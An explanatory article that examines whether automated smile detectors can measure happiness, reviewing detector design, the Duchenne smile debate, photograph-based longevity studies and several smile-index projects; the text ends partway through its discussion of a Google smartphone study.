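# Automated smile detection as a measure of happiness

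## How smile detectors work and what happiness means

Automated smile detection uses software to classify faces in images as smiling or not smiling. A smile detector usually also gives a confidence score, which estimates how likely its label is to be correct. Amazon and Google offer programmers ready-made smile detectors. Some researchers and companies have averaged the scores over many images of a person, place or period and used the average, called a smile index, as a measure of happiness. Other researchers object that a smile is poor evidence of what a person feels.

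A phone app could photograph its owner forty times a day and use a detector to score each face from 0 to 1. At the end of each month, the app could average the month's scores, about 1,200 in all, and show the owner the result under the heading "happiness", such as 0.31 in March and 0.36 in April.

A Google study by Poh, Liao and colleagues (2025), *Smartphone monitoring of smiling as a behavioral proxy of well-being*, analysed 405,448 video clips recorded over one week on the phones of 233 American adults. The front camera filmed for eight seconds at a time while the owner used the phone, and participants uploaded an average of about 231 clips a day. They had agreed to the filming for a study of heart rate and did not know that anyone would look at their smiles, so they had little reason to change their expressions for the detector. Poh and colleagues scored every usable frame, averaged the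 scores by hour and by day, and looked forward to "real-time monitoring of societal well-being".

### From photograph to score

Smile detection software first finds each face in the image, draws a box around it and usually marks landmarks such as the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth. It then crops the image to each box, so a birthday cake or a hospital bed in the background doesn't affect the score.

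Some detectors also straighten the crop. In *Developing a Practical Smile Detector*, Whitehill, Littlewort and colleagues describe an early system they designed for digital cameras and a social robot. They rotated and scaled every face until the eyes sat in the same place, then shrank it to a grey image 24 pixels wide. Careful alignment improved accuracy. Given one smiling and one unsmiling face, their best detector would pick the smiling one 98.0% of the time when people had marked the eyes by hand, and 96.4% when software had.

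The crop then goes to a classifier. Whitehill and colleagues used banks of image filters and a learning algorithm that weighted the filters' outputs. Newer detectors generally use a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers. Training tunes these numbers until the program's outputs match a set of labelled examples. Poh and colleagues used MobileNet, a network design small enough to run on a phone. Both kinds of classifier give each face a single score, and a threshold turns that score into a label.

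Suppliers report that number in different ways. Google calls it a "certainty value" in the documentation for its ML Kit face detector, and says that a face scoring 0.7 or more is likely to be smiling. The feature works only on faces turned less than 18 degrees to either side of the camera. Amazon's Rekognition service returns a true-or-false value and a separate confidence score from 0 to 100, which Amazon's reference page *Smile* defines as confidence "in the determination". In a sample response that Amazon publishes, the value is "false" and the confidence is 93.4, meaning the software is nearly certain that the man in the photograph is not smiling. Confidence therefore differs from smile intensity, or how strongly a face is smiling, although Poh and colleagues measure intensity by the logarithm of the smile probability.

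The same sample response contains scores for emotions, with "calm" at 72.8 and "happy" at 3.5. Software that infers what a person feels, rather than only describing their face, is emotion recognition, which European Union law treats differently from smile detection. In *FaceDetail*, the AWS reference page for the full list of facial attributes, Amazon says the emotion labels concern only "the physical appearance of a person's face" and tells customers not to treat them as a finding about anyone's internal state. Microsoft announced in a 2022 notice, *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition*, that it would retire its smile attribute along with those for emotion, age and gender.

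### What the training labels record

A network's definition of a smile depends on its training images and the people who labelled them. Poh and colleagues trained a network on 130,451 images, 47.1% of them with smiles, and three human raters labelled each face. On a test set of 10,721 images with five raters each, its classifications matched the raters' labels 90.8% of the time.

Those raters judged from a picture whether the face in it was smiling. Their labels don't record what the person felt. A bridesmaid with a splitting headache who smiles for the photographer is correctly labeled "smiling". The 90.8% is therefore how often the software agreed with the raters, and it would be the same if every smile in the test set had been merely polite.

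The labels used to train a smile detector can make it seem to measure happiness. Whitehill and colleagues collected 63,000 images from personal web pages and labelled them "happy", "not happy" or "unclear" according to whether the face showed a typical smile. A detector trained on these labels learns to find smiles, and the label "happy" is not evidence that the people pictured felt happy.

Whitehill and colleagues left the "unclear" images, 29% of the collection, out of both training and testing. Their accuracy figures therefore describe faces that people found easy to label, but an app that photographs its owner all day will also capture many unclear ones. Accuracy also depends on the source of the images. An earlier system of theirs made errors on fewer than 5% of faces in two standard collections but on almost 40% of faces from the web. They later trained one detector on 623 laboratory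 frames and another on 623 web images, then tested both on pairs of web faces. The laboratory-trained detector picked the smiling face 87.5% of the time, and the web-trained detector 94.1%.

### Action units and the Duchenne smile

Psychologists use the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978, to describe faces without emotional words. FACS breaks visible facial movement into numbered action units (AUs), each corresponding to the contraction of one muscle or group of muscles. Human coders train for many weeks, then go through photographs or video frame by frame and note which AUs are present and how strong they are. They record that the corners of the lips rose, for example, without judging why. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a long review of the evidence on faces and feelings, calls the system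 "purely descriptive".

Two of these units matter most for smiles. Every smile includes AU12, the lip-corner puller, in which the zygomaticus major muscle draws the corners of the mouth up towards the ears. In AU6, the cheek raiser, the outer part of the ring of muscle around the eye lifts the cheeks, narrows the eyes and wrinkles the skin at their outer corners. A smile that combines AU12 with AU6 is a Duchenne smile, named after Duchenne de Boulogne. He first reported it in 1862 after using electricity to isolate the action of facial muscles, according to *A Novel Test of the Duchenne Marker*.

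The Duchenne smile has long had a reputation as the genuine one. In *The Duchenne smile*, Ekman, Davidson and Friesen (1990) recorded people's faces as they watched pleasant and unpleasant films alone. Duchenne smiles occurred more often during the pleasant films and accompanied reports of positive emotion, while other smiles did not. In *Reconsidering the Duchenne Smile*, Girard, Shandar and colleagues tested another explanation, that strong smiles tend to push up the cheeks whatever the person feels. They examined 751 smiles from 136 people who had heard a joke, sung an improvised song, sat near flying darts or held a hand in ice water. The cheek raiser, AU6, predicted how amused people said they were, but the effect shrank by 64% once the analysis accounted for the strength of AU12, which makes AU6 a weak extra clue at best.

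An ordinary smile detector is roughly a test for AU12. Whitehill and colleagues set out to detect any smile that moves the zygomaticus major, even if no other muscle moves, and Poh and colleagues' network does not separate Duchenne smiles from other smiles. Other programs code each AU separately. Barrett and colleagues report that these programs' agreement with expert coders is above 90% for posed, well-lit faces seen from the front. When 38 such programs were tested on less controlled images in a 2017 contest, agreement fell below 83%.

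### Momentary affect and life satisfaction

The word "happiness" can refer to at least two things. Momentary affect is how good or bad a person feels at a given time. Life satisfaction is a person's own judgement of how well their life is going overall. The parent of a newborn, awake at four in the morning, may feel bad at that moment but still have high life satisfaction.

Official statistics distinguish affect from life evaluation. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly rich countries, does so in its guidelines on measuring subjective well-being, and adds a third component, eudaimonia, meaning a sense of worth and purpose. Close to 90% of its member states collect data on life satisfaction in national household surveys. The OECD notes that countries have settled on a standard measure of life satisfaction but still differ in how they measure affect.

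In practice, researchers measure both by asking people. Barrett and colleagues found no bodily or neural measure, alone or in combination, that reliably distinguishes an instance of one emotion from an instance of another. The changes in heart rate, sweating and brain activity during anger, for example, vary too much between episodes and between studies. Self-report has well-known faults, but researchers have no better measure to check a smile index against.

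Experience sampling measures momentary affect by asking people at random moments how they feel. In *Relationship of Momentary Volition to Occupational Experience and Life Perspective*, a study of undergraduates, each student received 55 text messages over a week, between 8 a.m. and 11 p.m. Each message linked to a short survey about the student's mood and current activity.

The day reconstruction method avoids interruptions by asking participants about the previous day. They divide it into episodes, such as the journey to work or lunch with a colleague, and report what they did and how they felt in each one. Going through the day systematically can reduce errors of memory. Researchers can also weight the ratings by the length of each episode. For example, a one-hour commute rated 2 and a three-hour dinner rated 5 average (1 × 2 + 3 × 5) ÷ 4, or 4.25. In *A survey method for characterizing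 daily life experience*, Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues (2004) tried the method on 909 employed women and found that the results corresponded closely to those of experience sampling.

Measuring life satisfaction requires a survey scale, which may be a single question. In one common version, which appears in *Validation of a Measure of Subjective Well-Being*, people say how they are "these days", taking all things together, by choosing one of three answers from "very happy" to "not too happy". The word "happy" is used here too, but about life as a whole. Longer scales include the Satisfaction With Life Scale, on which people rate how much they agree with five statements about their lives. The undergraduates in the texting study filled it in on paper, separately from the questions about their mood.

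*Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being* describes life satisfaction as a demanding judgement that people probably form only when asked, perhaps drawing on their current mood. The period a question covers also affects how people answer, according to *Affect and satisfaction time dependency*, an experience sampling study. People recall particular events when asked about the last half-hour, but rely partly on general beliefs about themselves when asked about the last year. About half of the reasons behind people's reports of their well-being concern their affective state. Momentary affect and life satisfaction therefore overlap, and a measure of one carries some information about the other but cannot replace it.

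### The four inferences

The imaginary phone app needs four inferences to get from its photographs to the word on its screen. First, it infers from an image that the face was smiling, which can go wrong when the light is poor or the head is turned. Second, it infers from the smile that the person felt good at that moment. This can be wrong even if the detector never makes a mistake, because a waiter may smile at difficult customers without feeling good. Third, it infers feelings over the whole month from feelings at the sampled moments, though it has pictures only of moments when its owner was looking at a phone, and none of a swim or a quarrel in the car. Fourth, it infers wellbeing from a month of feelings, though for most people wellbeing also includes how their life is going. Someone halfway through a gruelling degree might have many bad hours and still report a satisfying life.

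The dispute over smile indexes is about which of these inferences hold. Amazon sells software that infers a smile from an image, but warns customers against drawing conclusions about inner states. Poh and colleagues concede that a smile is "not a perfect proxy for happiness", yet they need something like all four inferences to call their averages a proxy of well-being. A more accurate detector would help only with the step from image to smile. Researchers need reports of feeling from the same people at the same moments to test the step from smile to feeling, and those people's answers about their lives to test the step to well-being. Poh and colleagues used neither for their 233 participants, and compared their averages with surveys of other people.

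## The case that smiles show how happy a person is

The best-known reason to expect smiles to show happiness is Paul Ekman's basic emotion theory, which holds that humans evolved a small set of emotions, each with its own facial expression. Ekman listed six: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. On this view, happiness makes people everywhere smile, and they don't have to learn to do so.

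In the 1970s, Ekman and Friesen used FACS to revive Duchenne's forgotten distinction between smiles of enjoyment and other smiles. Before then, according to the Association for Psychological Science, many psychologists had believed for decades that smiles reflected a wide range of emotions. Defenders of the theory do not claim that every facial expression is universal. In a public reply to Barrett, the Berkeley psychologist Dacher Keltner and a co-author pointed out that even Darwin claimed universality only for a specific set of expressions he had studied.

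### Display rules and the muscle around the eye

Under basic emotion theory, people can smile without being happy or be happy without smiling. Ekman explained both with display rules, which are social conventions about who may show which emotion, to whom and when. For example, an applicant rejected for a job might smile and thank the interviewer, and a card player with a winning hand might keep a straight face.

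Display rules also make the theory harder to test, because a researcher can attribute any mismatch between face and feeling to a rule. The Duchenne smile offered a way around this problem. If people can pull up the corners of their mouths (AU12) to be polite but cannot easily raise their cheeks (AU6), then AU6 should still mark real enjoyment. According to *The Dynamic Features of Lip Corners in Genuine and Posed Smiles*, Frank and Ekman speculated that most people can control AU12 at will but only about 20% can control AU6.

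The film experiment in Ekman, Davidson and Friesen's *The Duchenne smile* suited this idea well, because participants who watched alone had no one to be polite to. The researchers linked Duchenne smiles to pleasant films and reported enjoyment. They also recorded the brain's electrical activity and found, as they had predicted, that only Duchenne smiles occurred with a difference in activity between the brain's two halves.

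The best evidence for the marker is that three separate measures agree. But this agreement concerns the frequency of Duchenne smiles, which can be more common during pleasant films and still occur during many unpleasant ones. Girard and colleagues cite the experiment both as support for the marker and as one of the studies in which Duchenne smiles were frequent during negative emotion.

### Duchenne smiles as honest signals

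Sheldon, Corcoran and Sheldon (2021), in *Duchenne Smiles as Honest Signals of Chronic Positive Mood*, extend the claim from passing enjoyment to a person's usual mood. They start from research showing that people who feel good most of the time have social, functional and health benefits. Most people report a mood better than neutral, which would make sense if humans evolved to feel that way. Sheldon and colleagues argue that the Duchenne smile then evolved to alert others to the smiler's psychological fitness.

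Biologists call a signal honest if it is hard to fake. A small toad cannot croak as deeply as a large one, so rivals can trust that a deep croak comes from a large toad. Sheldon and colleagues think that unhappy people have similar trouble producing Duchenne smiles. Happy people can therefore use these smiles to recognise one another and cooperate, which adds to their advantages.

If this is right, someone's Duchenne smiles over a month would be evidence of their mood over that month. Sheldon and colleagues also review research in which eudaimonic activity (roughly, pursuing things worth doing) reliably produces positive mood, and they suggest that frequent Duchenne smiling may also be a sign of a eudaimonic personality. Their argument would therefore support most of the imaginary phone app's inference from smiles to wellbeing. They concede that some Duchenne smiles are not honest, although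 they consider these difficult to produce and often detectable. They also concede that the ability to produce and recognise such smiles may vary somewhat with cultural origin.

Krumhuber and Kappas (2022), in *More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express*, re-examined the studies that Sheldon and colleagues had cited. They divided the argument into three claims: that a Duchenne smile shows positive emotion, that it shows how strong the emotion is, and that it shows a lasting good mood. They judged the findings on these claims "mostly inconclusive, irrelevant, incomplete, and/or misread". They added that no single empirical article unanimously supports the idea that Duchenne smiles serve only to indicate positive feeling.

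That last standard is stricter than the honest-signal argument requires. A signal can carry information even if some people fake it, though how much it carries depends on how easily and how often they do.

Experiments suggest that people can fairly easily fake the Duchenne smile, the supposed mark of sincerity. *Can Duchenne smiles be feigned?* (Krumhuber and Manstead, 2009) compared spontaneous smiles at amusing material with smiles that participants posed on request, and found similar amounts of Duchenne smiling in both. In another experiment, reported in *The Psychologist*, Gunnery and colleagues asked 96 students to act out real pleasure, for example at a good exam grade, and feigned pleasure, for example at an unwelcome present. The students were acting both times, yet Duchenne smiles made up 31% of their smiles in the first case and 24% in the second.

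Krumhuber and Kappas would rather study what smiles do than what they express. A Duchenne smile tends to make a good impression and can cheer up the person who sees it, so a shop assistant has a reason to produce one even after a bad day.

### Strong smiles and sincere smiles

AU6 may appear in posed smiles simply because pulling hard on the corners of the mouth also raises the cheeks. Girard and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gosselin and colleagues asked people to move one action unit at a time. Many raised their cheeks when trying only to pull up the corners of their lips, and they did so more often the harder they pulled. According to *Darwin's Duchenne* (Mattson, Cohn and colleagues, 2013), Darwin thought that tightening around the eyes marked strong feeling in babies, whether positive or negative, and appeared in crying faces as well as smiles.

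Girard and colleagues also ran their analysis of 751 smiles in the other direction, using amusement to predict AU6. The effect of amusement on AU6 shrank by 79% once they took the strength of AU12 into account. AU6 was still a clue to amusement in strong smiles, where more AU6 came with somewhat more amusement, but not in weak ones.

A further study by Girard and three colleagues suggests that the marker helps little. Spice (2021), in *"Smiling Eyes" Likely Don't Signify True Happiness After All*, reports that the researchers recorded volunteers during the same kinds of task as in the earlier analysis. Duchenne smiles made up 90% of the volunteers' smiles when they reported positive emotion and 80% when they reported none.

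Suppose that 50 out of 100 smiles come from positive emotion. At these rates, 45 of the 50 happy smiles and 40 of the other 50 will be Duchenne smiles. Only 45 of the 85 Duchenne smiles, or 53%, are therefore happy ones, which is hardly better than the 50% that could be assumed without looking at anyone's eyes. The absence of AU6 is more informative, because only 5 of the 15 smiles without it, or 33%, are happy ones, but few smiles lack it.

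Human judges who watched the recordings still tended to think Duchenne smilers felt more positive emotion. A detector trained on labels from such judges would learn to make the same mistake.

The results count against the Duchenne marker more than against the idea that smiles follow feelings. In the analysis of 751 smiles, the strength of AU12 predicted amusement much better than AU6 did. Girard told Spice that it might be possible to detect how strongly someone feels positive emotions from their smile, but that this would take more than checking whether their eyes moved. A smile index that ignored the eyes might therefore lose little accuracy, as long as it measured how strongly people smiled.

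### Smiles around the world

Basic emotion theory also implies that people in different countries will make similar faces in similar situations. Cowen and Keltner (2020), in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, looked for this pattern in 6 million videos from 144 countries. With colleagues at Google, they used one neural network to label people's expressions and another to label what was going on around them.

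To train the expression network, English-speaking raters in India labeled 186,744 YouTube clips, each one to three seconds long, according to Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*. They chose from a list of words such as "amusement" and "triumph". The other network sorted 3 million of the videos into 653 contexts, including weddings, weightlifting and fireworks. Expressions labeled "amusement" occurred more often in videos of practical jokes, for instance, and those labeled "triumph" at sporting events. Across 12 world regions, 70% of the associations between expressions and contexts were the same.

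The context network's input also included the faces, so it might have classified a video as showing a joke because someone in it was grinning. The two networks' outputs would then have matched without being evidence about human behaviour. To rule this out, the researchers analysed the other 3 million videos with a network that used only titles and descriptions. The associations were slightly weaker but similar.

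Keltner told Anwar, who wrote about the study for Berkeley, that it supported Darwin's theory that people everywhere express emotion in their faces. But the study did not measure feelings, since nobody asked the people in the videos how they felt. In *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe*, Cowen and Prasad (2021) explain that they gave the raters no training or definitions because they wanted to know how an average person would perceive each expression. Cowen told Scientific American, "we don't know what somebody's feeling based on their facial muscle movements".

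To infer happiness from these contexts, a reader has to assume that people at weddings are mostly happy, which is a fair guess about guests as a group. But guests also smile because they are expected to, and a worldwide custom of smiling at weddings would produce the same association in the data as guests worldwide being happy.

Cowen, Brooks and colleagues did ask people about their feelings in a later experiment, published as *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*. They showed people 2,185 short videos of births, funerals, practical jokes, pets and much else. The participants, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan, recorded their faces with a webcam and reported which of 34 emotions they felt and how strongly. The researchers collected 45,231 reactions.

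They then tried to predict people's feelings from their faces. Predictions from one person's reaction were only modestly accurate. When the researchers averaged the expressions of everyone who had watched a video, they could predict the average feelings about it much better. The correlations were 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan, on a scale where 1 would mean perfect prediction. These figures are corrected for sampling error, so they estimate the correlations for very large audiences.

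This is stronger evidence than the 6 million videos provide, and it supports using averages more than single faces. But the conditions helped, because the researchers told participants on screen to use their faces "expressively", after some people in pilot runs said that they had suppressed their reactions. Someone checking a train time on a phone gets no such instruction. The researchers also averaged over many viewers of one video, whereas the app averages over many moments of one person's face, and that person may smile out of habit.

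The same experiment gives some support to the idea of display rules. People in Japan showed many emotions, including joy, much less intensely than people in North America and Europe, even though their facial movements expressed similar feelings. A model trained on faces from one country predicted feelings in the other much better once the researchers rescaled the intensity of expressions within each country. Without that step, ranking countries by the strength of their smiles could make people who show less emotion seem unhappy.

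### Smiles in old photographs

Other researchers have compared people's smiles in old photographs with how their lives turned out. If one smile can predict how a person's life will go over decades, it must reflect more than a passing feeling.

Harker and Keltner (2001), in *Expressions of Positive Emotion in Women's College Yearbook Pictures*, studied just over 100 women who had attended Mills College, an exclusive private college in California, around 1960. They rated the strength of AU6 and of AU12 in each woman's yearbook picture on five-point scales and added the two ratings. Women with higher totals scored higher on a well-being scale in surveys over the following decades. They were also more likely to marry by age 27 and were more satisfied with their marriages at 52. Adjusting for physical attractiveness made little difference.

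That scale combined emotional and physical health, so it did not directly measure momentary affect or life satisfaction. The World Database of Happiness, an archive of research findings, excludes the study on the grounds that it used "no valid measure of happiness".

Even if the results hold, they could arise because a warm smile reflects a lasting disposition to feel good, or because it makes other people friendlier and so leads to a better marriage. The smile would measure how happy the smiler is only in the first case. In the second, a woman who smiled warmly at everyone but felt nothing in particular would benefit just as much.

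Seder and Oishi rated how strongly students were smiling in a single Facebook profile photograph from their first semester at college, according to *What A "Facebook Smile" Reveals About Future Happiness*, the thesis behind their work. Students with stronger smiles reported higher life satisfaction about three and a half years later, shortly before graduating. The result appeared in two studies and held after adjusting for personality and first-semester life satisfaction.

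This is the most direct support that the photograph studies offer, because the pictures still added information after adjustment for the life satisfaction that students had reported earlier. But students choose their profile pictures and can post the one with the broadest smile, so the smile may reflect how they wanted to look as much as how they usually felt.

Two other studies extended the idea to divorce and death. *Smile intensity in photographs predicts divorce later in life* (Hertenstein and colleagues, 2009) based its conclusion on college yearbook pictures and photographs from childhood to early adulthood. Abel and Kruger sorted official photographs of 196 baseball players from the 1952 season into Duchenne smiles, other smiles and no smile. Young (2017), in *Replication failure*, reports that players with Duchenne smiles lived about seven years longer than those with less convincing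 smiles. They were half as likely to die in any given year as players who had not smiled.

Larger studies have been less encouraging. Freese, Meland and Irwin (2006), in *Expressions of positive emotion in photographs*, tried to repeat the yearbook findings with 3,007 men and women who graduated from Wisconsin high schools in 1957. Four coders sorted the photographs into Duchenne smiles, other smiles and no smile. The researchers then compared the groups' personality, marriage, health and well-being, mostly when the graduates were in their fifties.

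Most of the comparisons showed no significant difference. On a standard depression scale, women who had given a Duchenne smile averaged 9.3, those with other smiles 9.4 and those with no smile 9.7. The men's averages were 7.9, 8.0 and 7.9. One exception was marriage. About 83% of Duchenne smilers felt "very close" to their spouses at 53, against about 77% of those with other smiles. This difference was no longer significant when Freese and colleagues compared only people from the same school, and it did not hold up in later interviews, when the graduates were about 65.

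The replication was not exact. Freese and colleagues wanted to rate the strength of each smile, as Harker and Keltner did, but their coders did not agree well enough, so they used coarser categories. By their calculations, the larger sample more than made up for this. But if the strength of a smile matters, those categories could have missed it, and Girard and colleagues' findings on amusement make that a serious possibility. The Mills women were also more privileged than the people in the replication, and may have had more say over which picture went into the yearbook.

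Freese and colleagues then checked an assumption behind all of these studies, that someone who smiles in one photograph will smile in a similar way in the next. They found yearbook pictures from a year earlier of the same students at six of the schools. Of the 55 students who smiled in 1957, 43 (78%) had also smiled in 1956, compared with only 39% of those who did not smile in 1957.

The type of smile, however, showed no sign of carrying over from one year to the next, though the groups were small. Among students who smiled in both years, 42% of the 36 with a Duchenne smile in 1957 had a Duchenne smile in 1956, compared with 58% of the 19 with another kind of smile in 1957. Unless a Duchenne smile in a school photograph is a lasting trait, it is hard to see how one picture could predict a marriage thirty years later.

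The baseball result held up less well. In *Does smile intensity in photographs really predict longevity?*, Dufner, Brümmer and colleagues (2018) used the same photograph database and selection rules as Abel and Kruger to select 224 players, then added 527 others from around the same time. Coders classified each player's smile, other people rated how joyful the player looked, and three emotion recognition programs scored the face.

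The coders' classifications did not predict how long the players lived. The joy ratings and the computer scores did, but not after Dufner and colleagues accounted for birth year. Players from earlier generations seldom smiled in photographs and also died younger, so smiling players would outlive unsmiling ones on average even if smiling had nothing to do with health. Software that read every face correctly could still have produced this false connection.

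Longevity is an indirect test of whether smiles show happiness, because happy people may not live longer. Young mentions a 2015 study of 700,000 British women in which those who said they were unhappy were about as likely to die over the next ten years as those who said they were mostly or usually happy. So a perfect record of the players' happiness might not have predicted their lifespans either.

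## Attempts to measure happiness by counting smiles

A yearbook picture records one moment of one person's life. Software can score thousands of pictures of the same person, or millions from the same country, and the people who build smile indexes hope that having so many pictures will make up for how little each one shows.

The case for counting smiles starts from the drawbacks of surveys. Mitchell points out in *Aggregating Information Based on Geolocated Twitter Data* that international happiness reports take so much time, money and labour that they rely on limited samples or appear once a year at most. People also misremember how they felt and tire of filling in questionnaires. Some may not answer honestly when a question makes them uncomfortable, according to Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2016) in *The Effect of Pets on Happiness*. A phone camera avoids these problems because its owner is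 already looking at it and doesn't have to answer any questions. Abdullah, Murnane and colleagues (2015) emphasise in *Collective smile* that measuring mood from smiles, unlike measuring it from text, requires no translation.

The case for counting smiles also rests on averaging. Suppose an estimate of how the owner of the imaginary phone app feels is typically off by 0.3 when it comes from a single photograph. If the errors are independent, the typical error of an average is 0.3 divided by the square root of the number of photographs. That is 0.03 for 100 photographs and less than 0.01 for a month's 1,200, so the app could easily detect a rise from 0.31 in March to 0.36 in April. But averaging reduces only errors that vary from one photograph to the next. If the owner smiles at everything out of habit, every photograph is wrong in the same way, and so is the average.

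A handbook review, *Non-Traditional Measures of Subjective Well-Being and Their Validity*, cites two studies as "strong evidence" that smiling in photographs is a valid measure of well-being. One is Harker and Keltner's yearbook study, but most of its findings did not replicate in the larger Wisconsin sample. *MoodCam* (2024) describes a system for predicting mood from people's faces as they use their phones. It suggests the system could lead to timely help for mental illness and therapy chatbots that respond to a user's mood.

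### Mood Meter and Jetpac

One of the first large attempts took place at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, during a festival for its 150th anniversary. In *Mood Meter* (2012), Hernandez, Hoque and colleagues describe putting cameras in four busy places on campus for ten weeks. Software found the faces in view and scored each smile from 0 to 100. A large screen showed passers-by their own image, with a green smiley over each smiling face and a yellow neutral one over the rest, next to a barometer of the group's average. When the average passed 50, the screen showed everyone wearing a bow tie.

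The averages followed the university calendar. People smiled more at weekends. They smiled most on the day after graduation and least on the working days before the doctoral thesis deadline and the last day of classes. A good measure of campus mood would probably show much the same pattern.

However, the screen itself made people smile. Of the 266 people who were later asked and answered, 97% said it had made them smile at least sometimes. Most respondents also said they were more likely to stop and interact with it when they had free time or were already in a good mood. A student in a hurry might never face the camera, so the readings partly reflected who had time to interact with the screen. Students from one department hung up printed smiling faces to beat a rival lab, and Hernandez and colleagues had to exclude data from those periods.

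In a test on 178 pictures, the software found all 29 happy faces, but only 69% of the faces it labelled as smiling were happy, which implies about 13 false alarms. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that "mood" properly means something longer-lasting than a snapshot of smiles. They wanted to rename the project "smile meter", but the festival committee preferred the original name.

In 2014 Jetpac, a company with a travel guide app, ranked countries by "smile score". It calculated the scores from more than 150 million Instagram posts from 6,000 cities, according to IndiaSpend's *Which Country Is The World's Happiest?* Brazil came first, and Japan and Vatican City tied for last, as Live Science's *5 Wacky Ways to Quantify Happiness* reported. Jetpac's chief executive, Julian Green, told HuffPost UK that all previous methods, such as surveys, had been indirect. If happiness is a feeling, surveys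 are more direct than photographs, because people report what they feel in a survey, while a photograph shows only their faces.

Jetpac grouped photographs by venue, so a country's score included photographs of tourists. Vatican City has fewer than a thousand residents and millions of visitors, so its low score may only reflect how people behave in a basilica. Japan's low score may reflect the milder expressions of joy that Cowen and colleagues found there. Live Science raised the same doubt about toothy grins at the time.

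### The Smile Index

Abdullah and colleagues' Smile Index was a more careful effort. It covered 9 million geolocated tweets posted over 16 months from January 2012. As Mitchell explains, software searched the attached photographs for faces and counted the photographs in which at least one person was smiling. The index for a place and period was that count divided by the total number of photographs, including those with nobody in them.

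The index therefore depends on what people choose to photograph. Suppose the residents of a town post 1,000 photographs in an ordinary week and 200 of them show a smile, so the index is 0.20. The next week it snows, and they post the same number of ordinary photographs plus 500 of their snowy gardens. The index drops to 0.13, although nobody has smiled less. During Hurricane Sandy the index fell, as one would expect during a disaster, but it fell because people posted more photographs without faces.

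Group photographs have the opposite effect. If each person has an even chance of smiling, a portrait will count as smiling 50% of the time, but a picture of four friends will count 94% of the time. People probably take more group photographs at weekends, when the index was higher. The index also rose during the morning, dipped in the mid-afternoon and rose again in the evening, to levels well above those in other studies of mood. It went up on holidays and down after tragedies.

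Abdullah and colleagues state in their abstract that they validated the index against self-reported happiness and text-based measures. Neither the abstract nor Mitchell's fairly detailed account gives any correlations. It matters how close the agreement was and whether it was across days, cities or people, because an index could follow the national mood from day to day and still be useless for comparing two cities.

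Mitchell also reports that smiling was positively associated with income and with mostly white areas, and negatively associated with mostly Black areas. These differences may be real, but a detector that missed more smiles on darker skin would produce the same map. The study's detector compared light and dark patches in greyscale images. It was about 85% accurate on a standard set of faces, but this overall figure can hide differences in accuracy between groups.

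A common objection to the index is that people in some cultures smile less in photographs. Mitchell replies that even where people smile little, the share of smiling photographs can still rise and fall with events. This is a reasonable argument for using the index to follow one place over time, as long as photographic habits there stay the same, but it does not support using the index to rank countries.

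### Pet owners on Instagram

Wu and colleagues cited the Smile Index as a validated measure and used the same approach to compare individuals. To test whether pets make their owners happier, they collected more than 300,000 images that 2,905 Instagram users posted between June and December 2015.

They trained a neural network to recognise cats and dogs, which it did with over 96% accuracy. If the same kind of animal appeared in a user's pictures at different times, and not just within a single week, they classed the user as a pet owner. This gave them 982 owners and 1,923 others. They then used Face++, a face-analysis service, to get a smile confidence score from 0 to 100 for the largest face in each image. A user's happiness was the mean of these scores:

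happiness index = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) ÷ n

Here n is the number of the user's images that contain a face, and each s is the confidence score for one of them. Someone with three such images, scored 95, 90 and 10, would have a happiness index of 65. Wu and colleagues say they adopted the Smile Index's method, but their formula ignores photographs without faces, which lower the Smile Index. It also averages confidence scores, whereas the Smile Index counts each photograph as either smiling or not.

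The two groups' scores were distributed differently. Fewer pet owners scored in the lowest range, from 0 to 20, and more scored between 50 and 80. The difference was clearer among men than among women. A chi-square test, which checks whether two groups differ by more than chance would explain, gave a value of 84.27. If that value comes from counts of all 2,905 users, it corresponds to a weak association, about 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

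Wu and colleagues concluded that pet owners were generally happier, but they did not ask users how they felt or whether they had a pet. Someone with a puppy has more reasons to laugh in front of a camera, but may feel no better than anyone else the rest of the day. People who like to share pictures of their dog may also like to share cheerful pictures of themselves. Wu and colleagues note that Instagram users tend to post positive images. They also found that women scored higher than men and concluded that women were happier, but the scores could just as well mean that women smile more for photographs.

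### Google's smartphone study

Poh and colleagues avoided several of these problems in a study for Google that appeared in December 2025. Their 233 participants were not posing for followers or playing with a screen that rewarded smiles. The researchers also had many clips of each person, so they could compare the same person on a Monday and a Sunday.

The phone recorded only within ten minutes of being unlocked, and only when a face was in view. It cropped each clip to the participant's face. Participants then reviewed the clips and chose which to upload, and the typical participant approved about 84%. To protect privacy, the researchers rightly told them to delete any clips that showed other people or anything sensitive. This probably removed some of the moments that matter most to a measure of happiness, such as a friend leaning in to see a joke, or tears after a phone call. Participants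 also knew when they were being filmed, because the camera's indicator light came on.

The smile model was 90.8% accurate, and its accuracy hardly varied between groups. It was 90.6% for men and 91.2% for women, and between 90.9% and 91.6% for light, medium and dark skin. This is an improvement on the Smile Index, where differences between areas could be due to the detector being more accurate for some groups than others.

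However, 41.4% of the faces in the test set were smiling, while people looking at their phones seldom smile. Suppose that only 50 out of 1,000 frames show a smile, and that the model is right 90.8% of the time for both smiling and unsmiling faces. It will detect 45 of the 50 smiles but also mistake 87 unsmiling faces for smiling ones. Poh and colleagues averaged the logarithm of the smile probability instead of counting smiles, so small differences between very low probabilities also affect their results. The 90.8% is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of their averages.

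To find the weekly pattern, they subtracted each person's average score from each of that person's scores. Smile intensity was lowest on Monday, rose during the week apart from a slight dip on Thursday, and peaked on Sunday. This pattern had a correlation of 0.92 with the happiness that Americans reported on each day of the week in a Gallup-Healthways poll, although this is based on only seven data points.

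The same poll asked about smiling and laughter, and the model's scores correlated with those answers at 0.93, as closely as they did with reports of happiness. This suggests that the model detects smiles in everyday life, but it cannot show that the scores measure anything beyond smiling.

On weekdays, smile intensity dipped around 9 a.m. and 3 p.m. and rose in the evening. At weekends the morning dip disappeared. The daily pattern correlated at 0.80 with positive feelings measured in an earlier study that used the day reconstruction method.

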